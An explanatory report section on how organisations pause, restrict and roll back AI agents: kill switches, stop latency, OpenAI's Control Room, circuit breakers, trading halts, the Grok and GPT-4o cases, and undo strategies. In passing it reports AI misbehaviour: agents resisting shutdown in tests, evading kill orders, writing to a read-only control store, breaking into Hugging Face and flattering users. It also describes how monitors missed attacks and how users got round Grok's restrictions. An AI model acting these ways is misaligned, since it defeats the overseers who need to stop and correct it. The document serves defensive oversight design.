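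After that, the insurer revokes the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give its program access to other systems. This keeps the pause in force even if a copy of the program is running on a forgotten machine. MuleSoft's product blocks credentials this way, and the company told customers that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". That can be true only of credentials the product knows about, and an agent may have copied a key into a script. Some keys also remain valid until they expire because the services that accept them do not check with the issuer each time.

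The order of these steps assumes the agent can safely keep its access for a few more minutes. If it is emptying an account, the insurer has to revoke its access first and accept that some claims will be left half-finished.

Finally, someone confirms that the agent has stopped at every site. The control panel may show that the agent has stopped when the panel has only sent the order. Records that the agent does not write are better evidence: the bank shows no new payments, the mail queue has stopped growing, and the provider's meter shows no requests from the insurer's account. If any of these still shows new activity, part of the system is still running.

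### Keeping the control outside the agent

Typing "stop" is the easiest way to pause an agent and often works, but the instruction is only text that the model weighs against its task and the rest of its input. A model that has misread its task may misread the instruction too, and during a long task an early instruction can drop out of the text the model can process. Some models have also acted against their own shutdown in tests. The agent that obeyed a stranger had the opposite problem, but both problems arise because the model judges who has authority over it.

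Perez therefore argues that authentication and enforcement should both work independently of the agent, so that it cannot decide whether a valid order binds it or disable whatever enforces the order.

The drawback is that an outside switch may not detect that the agent is halfway through moving a set of files, which the agent's own working record shows. The insurer can use both by having the software give the agent two minutes' notice to finish and leave its work in order, then cut it off at the deadline whatever it replies. The agent's cooperation makes the pause tidier but isn't required.

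*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) demonstrates outside controls on a small scale. The post starts from another developer's account of four agents that ran for eleven days while every health check showed green. Two of them were passing messages back and forth in a loop thousands of times a day, and nobody noticed until the bill reached $47,000. The health checks stayed green because they only tested whether the software was running.

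Hemingway wrote a short program that imitates the problem without running up real charges. It calls a simulated paid tool about five times a second and never stops on its own. He then tests four controls: an external switch combined with a step limit, a spending cap, a pause that waits for a person's approval, and a check for repeating patterns. In the first test, the program checks the switch before each step and stops after 50 steps, or about ten seconds, even if no one has used the switch.

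The sample code also puts the switch in the wrong place. It uses an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. A running program normally has its own copy, so an operator could not stop it by changing the setting from outside, but the agent's own code could alter the copy. Hemingway suggests a separate data store for real use, which avoids this problem. The code also lets the agent continue if the setting is missing, although the post recommends controls that fail closed, meaning they halt the system if they fail.

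This is one practitioner's demonstration, with simulated costs and code that Hemingway wrote with AI help. The program in the first test contains no language model, so the test cannot show how well the switch would work against a capable agent trying to get around it. Keeping the switch in a separate data store would not be enough on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote to a store that should have been read-only to them, so the operator has to test that the agent cannot write to the switch.

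### Stop latency

Even a well-placed switch acts only after somebody has noticed the problem and decided to use it. Stop latency therefore has four parts. If a fleet of agents carries out r harmful actions a minute, the number that take effect is roughly

N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_cut + t_finish).

Pausing a running system takes time at four stages: detecting the problem, deciding to stop, cutting off the agents and letting work in progress finish. For example, a fleet of agents might take 200 actions a minute, all of them harmful once the fault begins.

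| Stage | Time | Actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | 2,000 |
| Decision | 5 minutes | 1,000 |
| Cut | 35 seconds | 117 |
| Work in progress | 2 minutes | 400 |
| Total | 17 minutes 35 seconds | 3,517 |

An instantaneous cut would prevent only 117 of about 3,500 actions, or 3%. Detecting the fault in half the time would prevent 1,000. Having the software pause the fleet as soon as the alarm goes off, with a person reviewing the pause afterwards, would also prevent 1,000 but would cause more unnecessary pauses. The estimate of 400 actions for work in progress is probably too high, since no new actions start after the cut. If the remaining actions finish evenly over the two minutes, about 200 take effect.

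A faster switch becomes important once the earlier stages are automatic. If software detects the fault in five seconds and doesn't need anyone's permission to act, the agents take about 133 actions before they lose access, 117 of them during the 35 seconds it takes to cut that access.

Some systems can avoid the problem by delaying their effects. If every action waited 20 minutes in a queue, and the halt froze the queue, none of the 3,517 would get through. The insurer could easily hold its letters for 20 minutes, but a system that blocks stolen bank cards could not wait that long.

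Perez notes that Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 asks developers to state how long a rollback, or turning a feature off, takes to reach every endpoint. This figure is useful, but it leaves out the time needed for detection and decision, which took 15 of the 17.5 minutes in the example.

Some harmful behaviour may never set off an alarm. In a test of the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, the monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. Anthropic had specially designed the attacks, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary faults. Still, a company should not assume it will detect the next problem within ten minutes just because it detected the last one that quickly.

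### OpenAI's central halt system

The 35 seconds in the example come from a real system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026), a central service that tracks every workload using a model in the company's research, including training, evaluation and data processing. The service halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The stop can be delayed because the software keeps a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, so that it doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. A stopped job can continue until its stored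 permission expires. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay and eventually make the stop immediate.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is back. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut itself off from its own model. But an ordinary breakdown also halts the research. An AI company can tolerate that, but a hospital might not be able to, and the insurer would need people ready to take over the claims.

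The system acts on the model, so it has the limitation Perez describes. A script that an agent has already started can keep running without further output from the model, so stopping it also requires shutting down the sandbox. Control Room now covers all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads, and the company is extending it to others. OpenAI's public products rely on separate arrangements for taking a model out of service.

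The human part of the process can take far longer than 35 seconds. In August 2026, OpenAI described a procedure in which it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both periods ran their full length, the 35 seconds would be less than 1% of the total time, and the fleet in the example would have carried out 12,000 actions before the cut began.

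Those are upper limits, and the rule sensibly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It has apparently made some progress, since a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training, which should have no internet access, has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is easier to say of an attack it has already studied, but even a much smaller improvement in detection would matter more than cutting the 35 seconds to zero. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

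Resuming has taken much longer than stopping. After the July incident and early signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, a significant number of other research workloads were still on hold until they could be moved to more secure environments, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

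### Brief interruptions

People will hesitate to press a button if undoing the effect may take weeks. They are more likely to act early if they can interrupt a system briefly and resume it easily. Herrmann calls the capacity for such interventions "intervenability" and distinguishes it from an emergency stop, which ends a process completely. An intervention changes the behaviour of an automated system for a limited time, after which automated control resumes.

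Herrmann's example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees small children approaching can halt the car until they have passed, then let it continue. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel for a moment or tell the car to change direction earlier this time. None of these interventions permanently changes the parking system. Halting the car is like rejecting a decision in a system that decides individual cases, and letting the system decide again after a deadline or when new information arrives.

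The interface for such interventions has to show people the relevant part of what the system is doing, suggest possible steps, and let them start, end and sometimes revise an intervention quickly. It should also make clear when the system has resumed. The intervention ends by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch the system back on.

When a pause is cheap, people also need less evidence before they act. In the earlier insurer example, about 4.5% of alarms were genuine, a faulty batch did 400,000 euros of harm, and a full stop cost 20,000. Suppose a half-hour pause costs 500 euros and gives a handler time to check some files, and the insurer stops the system fully only if the handler finds a fault. If the check is reliable, the expected loss after an alarm is 500 euros plus 4.5% of 20,000, or about 1,400 euros, compared with 20,000 for stopping at once and about 18,200 for continuing.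 Even if the check misses one fault in five, the expected loss is only about 4,900 euros.

If the check is reliable, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds about 0.13%, compared with 5% for an immediate full stop. A handler's hunch or a few angry phone calls could easily justify a pause.

Automatic resumption suits the parked car because the driver can see that the children have gone. It is riskier when the system may be faulty, because a half-hour timer can run out while the handler is still on the phone. The insurer should therefore extend the pause until the handler has checked the files.

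## Restricting a system without stopping it

Even a half-hour pause delays insurance claims that could still be processed under a restriction. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a "containment ladder" from IBM. It starts by slowing an agent's tool use, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a shutdown from which the agent cannot recover. The insurer could choose among eight common restrictions, but only if it had prepared for them.

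| Restriction | Example at the insurer | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rate or spending limit | The agent pays a limited number of claims an hour | A counter outside the agent that every payment passes through |
| Read-only access | The agent reads files but changes nothing | Separate credentials for reading and writing |
| Withdrawal of one tool or credential | The agent loses the bank connection but keeps the surveyors' calendar | A separate credential for each tool |
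| Human approval | A handler confirms each water-damage rejection | A label for each kind of action, a holding queue and enough staff |
| Switching off one feature | The agent stops writing letters | A setting for each feature that the software checks while running |
| Exclusion of one group | Customers with the reworded policy get no automatic decisions | A reliable record of who belongs to the group |
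| Quarantine of one session | One suspicious claim is frozen, along with the agent's work on it | Separate memory and credentials for each session |
| Diversion | Risky requests go to a weaker model | A classifier to recognise them and a second model kept ready |

A firm can restrict one category of a system's decisions only if it records that category. If the insurer's software doesn't store the type of damage with each rejection, nobody can hold back the water-damage rejections alone. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the same problem for businesses that build products on its models. If a business labels each end user's requests with an identifier, OpenAI can temporarily cut off a single user suspected of preparing a cyberattack, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole business.

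Collecting more categories has a drawback, however. Anthropic might have avoided withdrawing two models from everyone in June 2026 by checking every customer's nationality, but it would have had to hold a lot of sensitive data for a restriction it might never need again.

### Limiting speed, access and decisions

A rate limit often works like a bucket of tokens. The bucket holds at most B tokens, and software refills it at r tokens an hour. Each action uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the action has to wait for a new token. The agent can therefore take at most B + r × t actions in t hours. With B = 10 and r = 30, the insurer's agent can pay ten claims at once after a storm, but no more than 40 in an hour, even if something has gone wrong.

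Such a limit reduces harm before anyone notices a fault. For the runaway fleet in the earlier example, a cap of 20 actions a minute instead of 200 would have cut the harmful actions from about 3,500 to about 350, plus any initial burst, even if detection took just as long. But the cap would slow the fleet's ordinary work whenever that work required more than 20 actions a minute.

A limit on the number of payments needs a spending limit alongside it, because a single payment can be for 200 euros or 200,000. To enforce the spending limit, the software has to reserve the money before each payment. Otherwise ten copies of the agent can check the same remaining balance at the same moment, and each can spend all of it.

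Read-only access stops an agent from altering records or moving money, but an agent that can read customer files and send email can still send those files to anyone. Removing the email tool as well would prevent leaks by email.

Human approval works best for a narrow class of actions. Bengio and colleagues cite a framework from Singapore's government that suggests using it for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. At ten minutes a case, 40 water-damage rejections a day would take one handler just under seven hours. Approving all of, say, 600 claims would take 100 hours, and the permission experiments suggest that the handlers would probably soon stop reading them properly. OpenAI advises developers of security agents to block the action when no reviewer is available.

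### Restricting features, users and sessions

Switching off a feature can stop it from causing further harm, but cannot retrieve information it has already exposed. In October 2026, researchers gained access to 6,800 shared conversations with Muse, Meta's AI agent, including internal company documents. Meta suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). According to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026), 40 shared pages that were tested no longer opened after the suspension. But their addresses remained in the public records of internet domain names, where the researchers had found conversation titles.

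A company can exclude a group of users only if it can recognise them. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit, Fortune (2025) reported. The company needed the age-checking system it introduced at the same time. Users had entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one, according to a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, written while the company was still working on the ban.

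Quarantine freezes one session while the others continue. If a claimant's document contains hidden instructions to the agent, the insurer can freeze the session handling that claim. Tencent Cloud runs each agent session on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and clears the machine's memory when the session ends, according to Bengio and colleagues. When it quarantines a session, the insurer should copy the memory before it is cleared, because investigators will need it. An agent that also writes to a memory shared by all its sessions may already have passed the instructions to other sessions. Bengio and colleagues recommend saving earlier versions of an agent's memory so that developers can restore one.

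AI firms use diversion mainly against misuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check each request to the model, along with any files and search results it reads. If a classifier flags a request as potentially dangerous hacking work, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the older model until they switch back. Users can also choose to have the conversation pause.

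OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar diversion from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, and says it may also affect legitimate security work. OpenAI planned to switch from checking whole accounts to checking individual requests in most cases, which would make such mistakes less disruptive. Diversion suits dangers that come from a model's ability. It would not have helped the insurer, because a weaker model is unlikely to be better at reading a badly worded clause.

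### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is an algorithm that decides when to impose a restriction and when to lift it. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in *Release It!* (2007), naming it after the switch that protects an electrical circuit from overload. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means work is flowing and "open" means it is not.

| State | What happens to new work | When the state changes |
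|---|---|---|
| Closed | The system handles it, and the breaker records the results of the latest n cases | The breaker opens if f of those cases fail |
| Open | It goes to a fallback, such as a handler | After a waiting time T, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The system handles k trial cases; the rest go to the fallback | The breaker closes if no more than a of the trials fail, and otherwise opens again |

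In most software, a failure shows up as an error message or a missing reply. The insurer's system gave neither sign, because its wrong rejections looked the same as its correct ones. Its breaker would have to count something else, such as the number of rejections in a random sample that handlers overturn.

Suppose handlers normally overturn 2% of sampled rejections, and the breaker opens when they overturn five of the latest 50. A system working normally would reach five in about 0.3% of samples of 50. Checking after every case would cause false alarms more often than that, because the count could reach five by chance at any check. If a fault raised the overturn rate to 30%, a full sample of 50 would almost certainly open the breaker.

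The trial before full service resumes needs as much thought. A system that still had the fault would get all of five trial cases right 17% of the time, and the breaker would then close, restoring full service. Requiring twenty correct cases out of twenty would almost always catch the fault, but a sound system would fail that test a third of the time. If one failure in twenty is allowed, a sound system passes 94% of the time and the faulty one less than 1%.

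The trial cases must be water-damage rejections, because storm claims would not show whether the fault remains. A handler should check each rejection before the letter goes out, so that the trial does no harm. If nobody repairs the fault, an automatic breaker will keep returning to the half-open state and running new trials. Engineers often lengthen the wait after each failed trial, and for serious faults the insurer could require a person to start the next trial.

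### Limits and halts in electronic trading

Financial regulators have required restrictions of this kind for years, because a faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. According to Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, their controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

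With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer whose program has gone wrong cannot raise its own limit. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule doesn't set specific limits, because an order that is reasonable for a large bank could ruin a small firm. Firms can therefore choose badly, and the rule was already in force when Knight Capital's faulty software flooded the market with orders in 2012. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists failures it has found since then. Some firms set limits too high for their business. Others exempted certain types of order or lacked procedures for ending temporary increases. An insurer that raises its AI agent's payment limit after a storm could easily forget to lower it again.

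FINRA also recommends guarding against many small orders that together move the price. A firm can compare each order with the price when the first was sent, instead of the latest price, which the earlier orders have already shifted. Monitoring an AI system for drift requires a fixed baseline for the same reason.

In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order, which lets it cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the others. The regulation also requires firms to limit how many times a strategy can run. Once a strategy reaches the limit, the system disables it until a designated staff member turns it back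 on.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. In the US, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, but neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate mechanism pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. For large companies, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes.

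A halt gives people time to check whether prices reflect news or panic, but traders who expect one may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Chen, Petukhov and colleagues later built a mathematical model, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, in which a circuit breaker makes a price near the threshold more likely to reach it.

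China's experience fits the theory. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again on the fourth, when it fell the remaining two points within minutes of the market reopening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. Thresholds so close together gave sellers a strong reason to sell quickly, but the market might have fallen anyway, and two days are not enough to prove that the halts caused the rush.

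The American evidence is more favourable. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. In 2021 a working group of exchanges and other market participants, which was partly assessing its own members' system, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

A firm can avoid much of this problem by withdrawing a harmful AI feature before announcing the withdrawal. Advance notice makes more sense when a sudden loss of service would hurt users.

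### How users got round the limits on Grok

In the best-documented restriction of an AI product, the company acted slowly and left ways around the restriction. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day.

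On 8 January, X limited image creation through that account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing for any user. A rate limit could have taken effect much earlier. A cap at three times the previous daily average would have limited Grok to posting about 940,000 images in those nine days, though it would also have blocked harmless requests.

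The restrictions did have an effect on X. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half in late December to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. A paywall would mainly reduce the number of images, so the lower share suggests that X had also begun to tighten its filters.

Users could still turn to Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics found produced far more explicit images than its account on X, including full nudity. TechSpot reported that The Verge could still make such edits with free accounts in Britain, where X said it was blocking them to comply with the law.

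Nine Reuters reporters also tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In mid-January it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, often after the reporters had warned it that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. At the end of the month it did so for 29 of 43. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly identical requests, so it was clearly feasible to restrict what Grok would draw wherever people used it.

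### Whether partial measures postpone a needed halt

Experts, regulators and victims told Fortune (2026) that the paywall did not solve the problem. A partial measure can let a firm appear to act while it keeps the profitable part of a harmful service running. X had an incentive to do so. On 6 January its head of product announced record engagement, without mentioning the images. The restrictions also eased some political pressure. The British government claimed vindication after the second one, although the media regulator, Ofcom, continued its investigation.

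One argument for partial measures is that people will use a mild restriction sooner than a drastic one, and the earlier expected-loss comparison suggests that they should. But this argument depends on the person deciding wanting to prevent the harm. X had mild restrictions available from the start and took eight days to use one.

The better a restriction works, the less a delayed halt matters. Suppose a fault does one unit of harm a day, and a hesitant firm would halt the system after nine days. If the firm instead restricts the system after two days and prevents 80% of the harm from then on, total harm stays below nine units as long as it halts the system before day 37. If the restriction prevents only half the harm, the firm has until day 16. A restriction that users can easily get round may prevent much less harm than the firm believes, so the firm should measure the harm on every route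 users can take.

The harm a halt would cause also matters. A full stop at the insurer would hurt people with damaged homes, but nobody stood to lose as much if X switched off the editing of photographs of real people everywhere while it repaired the filters.

To avoid using a restriction as an excuse, a firm can decide in advance what the restriction must achieve, by when, and what happens if it fails. X could have promised to switch off such editing on all its services if, after two days, Grok still complied with more than 5% of test requests for sexualised images of real people. Grok complied with 82% of requests in the first Reuters test.

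## Undoing what a system has done

Switching off Grok's photo editing would have prevented new images but not removed the ones already posted. Undoing involves two tasks that people easily confuse: returning the system to an earlier version so that it stops making the mistake, and reversing the effects of the mistakes it has already made.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, explains why restoring an agent's context, the text it is working from, differs from undoing its changes to the outside world. The context is only data, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. Changes to the outside world are only partly reversible, and the extent depends on the action.

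### Returning to an earlier version

A firm can return only to a version it has kept, and the model is just one part of that version. What the system does also depends on the prompt (the standing instructions that the software sends with each request), the settings, the connected tools and the reference documents. At the insurer, only the policy documents had changed before the faulty Monday, so restoring last month's model would have made no difference. The insurer should store all these parts under one version number and record that number with each decision, so that it can later identify the decisions that came from the faulty version. Because the insurer buys its model from a provider, it also needs to know how long the provider will keep the old model available.

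A staged release reduces how much there is to undo. The firm gives the new version a small share of the work and increases the share only if the results look good. Suppose the insurer handles 600 claims a day and a new version mishandles one in 200. In full use it would mishandle three claims a day, but with 5% of the claims it would mishandle about one a week. But evidence also arrives more slowly. The new version must handle about 600 claims to have a 95% chance of mishandling at least one, which takes one day in full use and twenty days at 5%. A small first stage reveals common faults much sooner. If the new version mishandled one claim in five, 14 claims would give the same 95% chance, and it would handle that many within half a day.

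Even a complete return to the old version leaves behind whatever the new one wrote. If the insurer's agent keeps a memory, it may contain a note that the policy excludes burst pipes, and the restored model will read and follow that note. A cache may keep supplying stored answers. The finance department's forecast still includes the wrong rejections, and so does any data the insurer has set aside to train its next model.

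Restoring only some parts of a system can also leave them inconsistent with each other. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on a system for saving and restoring agents' sandboxes, points out that many agent tools restore the files but not the programs running alongside them, which may still rely on the newer files. The agent's notes can cause the same problem if they describe changes that the restore has removed. Some notes are still worth keeping, such as the reason an attempt failed. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore restores facts about the abandoned attempt to their earlier state and keeps the lessons that still apply.

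### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Users had the old version back about four days after the release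 was complete. The prompt change restricted the model's behavior while staff carried out the slower rollback.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. But people tend to like flattery, so a larger trial that measured approval would probably have given the same result. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had approved. In Perez's terms, the firm had the evidence but gave more weight to the wrong people's knowledge.

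The suspected cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

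Restoring the old version could not reverse anything people had done on the model's advice. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memories of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and replacing the model does not by itself correct those memories.

### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

In 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital flooded the market with orders. The company tried to fix the fault by removing its newest code, but this made things worse, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

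In late July 2012, Knight installed new code, a few servers at a time, on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Releasing the code in stages was sensible, but the stock exchange programme it was written for did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the servers would handle the programme's orders.

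When the market opened that day, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed purchases and sales, without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they developed the same fault.

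In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's automated trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay another $12 million to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight had restored its old code but not the old format of its orders. The old code had been harmless only because no order used the flag, and nobody had tested it with orders that did. The insurer could make a similar mistake by restoring last year's software while its website still uses this year's claim form. A rollback is much safer if all the parts return to a combination that has already worked. Disconnecting the servers from the market first would have limited Knight's losses whatever the cause, but its staff had no procedure for when to do so.

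After the trading stopped, Knight had about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Restoring an earlier version of the software could not reverse those trades, and Knight lost $460 million on the resulting positions.

### Which effects people can reverse

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if another action, such as a refund, can make up for it at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class for actions that change nothing and another for those that are hard to recover from. It also suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each class.

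| Class | Example at the insurer | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a claim | Act alone |
| Restorable | Changing a claim's status after saving the old one | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Overpaying a regular repair firm, which can deduct the sum from its next bill | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Cancelling a surveyor's access to the system | Ask each time |
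| Irreversible | Sending medical details to the wrong address | Never act alone |

For an exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state and permission to write it back without anyone else's help. They also require that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Even an insurer with excellent logs can't restore the earlier state exactly if the claimant has already read the rejection online. An action's class can therefore change over time. A wrong rejection is restorable on Monday afternoon but at best compensable once the contractor has posted the letter.

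What the agent did earlier also matters, because an otherwise harmless message can leak private data once the agent has read it. Waghmare and Sufi wrote a rule that treats outgoing messages as irreversible from that point unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval for any action that writes data. In harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Its entire advantage depends on treating the agent's reading of web pages as a possible way for data to leak.

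They also classified 536 tools that AI applications can use. About 62% had no effect. Of the other 203, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These are draft judgements, and when Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, with AI assistance, the review placed only two tools in that class. By either count, few of the tools that change anything offer a dependable way to undo the change.

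### Snapshots, logs and sagas

The simplest way to prepare for an undo is to take a snapshot, a copy of the whole state at one moment. Restoring it also erases everything other people have done since. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a file that an agent had edited deleted a colleague's later paragraph every time. A log of each change can allow a more selective undo. When the software removed only the agent's edit, the colleague's paragraph survived. When both had changed the same line, a person had to decide. An undo that reverses "the last change" is riskier still. When a colleague had added work to a shared code repository after the agent, this kind of undo removed the colleague's change from the latest version and kept the agent's.

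Databases offer a stronger guarantee called a transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or all have no effect. But a transaction can keep other users waiting for the records it needs, which is a serious problem if it runs for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, that offsets it. If everything works, the database runs T₁ to Tₙ. If the job fails after step j, it runs

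T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

The price is that other people can see and use the result of each step before the whole job is finished.

Suppose the insurer also replaces broken washing machines from its own warehouse. An agent creates an order record, reserves a machine, charges the claimant's card for the part of the cost the policy doesn't cover, emails a delivery date and deletes the file with the claimant's scanned receipt.

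| Step that fails | What the earlier steps leave behind | How to clean up, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Create the record | Nothing | Nothing to do |
| Reserve the machine | An order without a machine | Cancel the order |
| Charge the card | An order, and a machine that nobody else can have | Release the machine, cancel the order |
| Send the email | The same, plus a charge on the card | Refund the card, release the machine, cancel the order |
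| Delete the file | A complete order and a leftover file | Try the deletion again |

The order of the clean-up matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The refund needs the payment reference in the order record, so the agent must issue the refund before removing the record. The last row is an exception to the saga's usual method. Failing to delete a file does not justify cancelling somebody's washing machine, so the agent should finish the job instead.

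The email and the deletion come last because they are the hardest to undo. If reserving a machine and charging a card each fail 1% of the time, an agent that sent the email first would have to cancel about 2% of the deliveries it promised. It could apologise but not unsend the email. Deleting the receipt is worse, because the file is lost if there is no other copy. The insurer could hide such files for 30 days before deleting them. If an irreversible step has to come early, for example because the agent must send the receipt to the manufacturer before it can reserve a machine, a person should approve that step.

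### When nobody knows whether a step worked

The table covers cases where the agent can tell which step failed, but often it can't. If the connection drops after the agent has told the bank to charge the card, the charge may or may not have gone through. Trying again may charge the claimant twice, but doing nothing may leave the bill unpaid.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents recover when the confirmation of an action is lost, using 12 simulated business workflows. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that just retried duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, recovering in about 21% and 22% of cases when they just retried.

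The most effective remedy was to have the services outside the agent detect repeated instructions. The software can attach a unique key to each instruction, and a bank that receives the same key twice then acts only once. Keys alone helped little because only three of the twelve workflows used services that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise them, the commercial models recovered in 97% of cases and duplicated nothing. The insurer should therefore ask whether its bank recognises such keys before letting an agent make payments.

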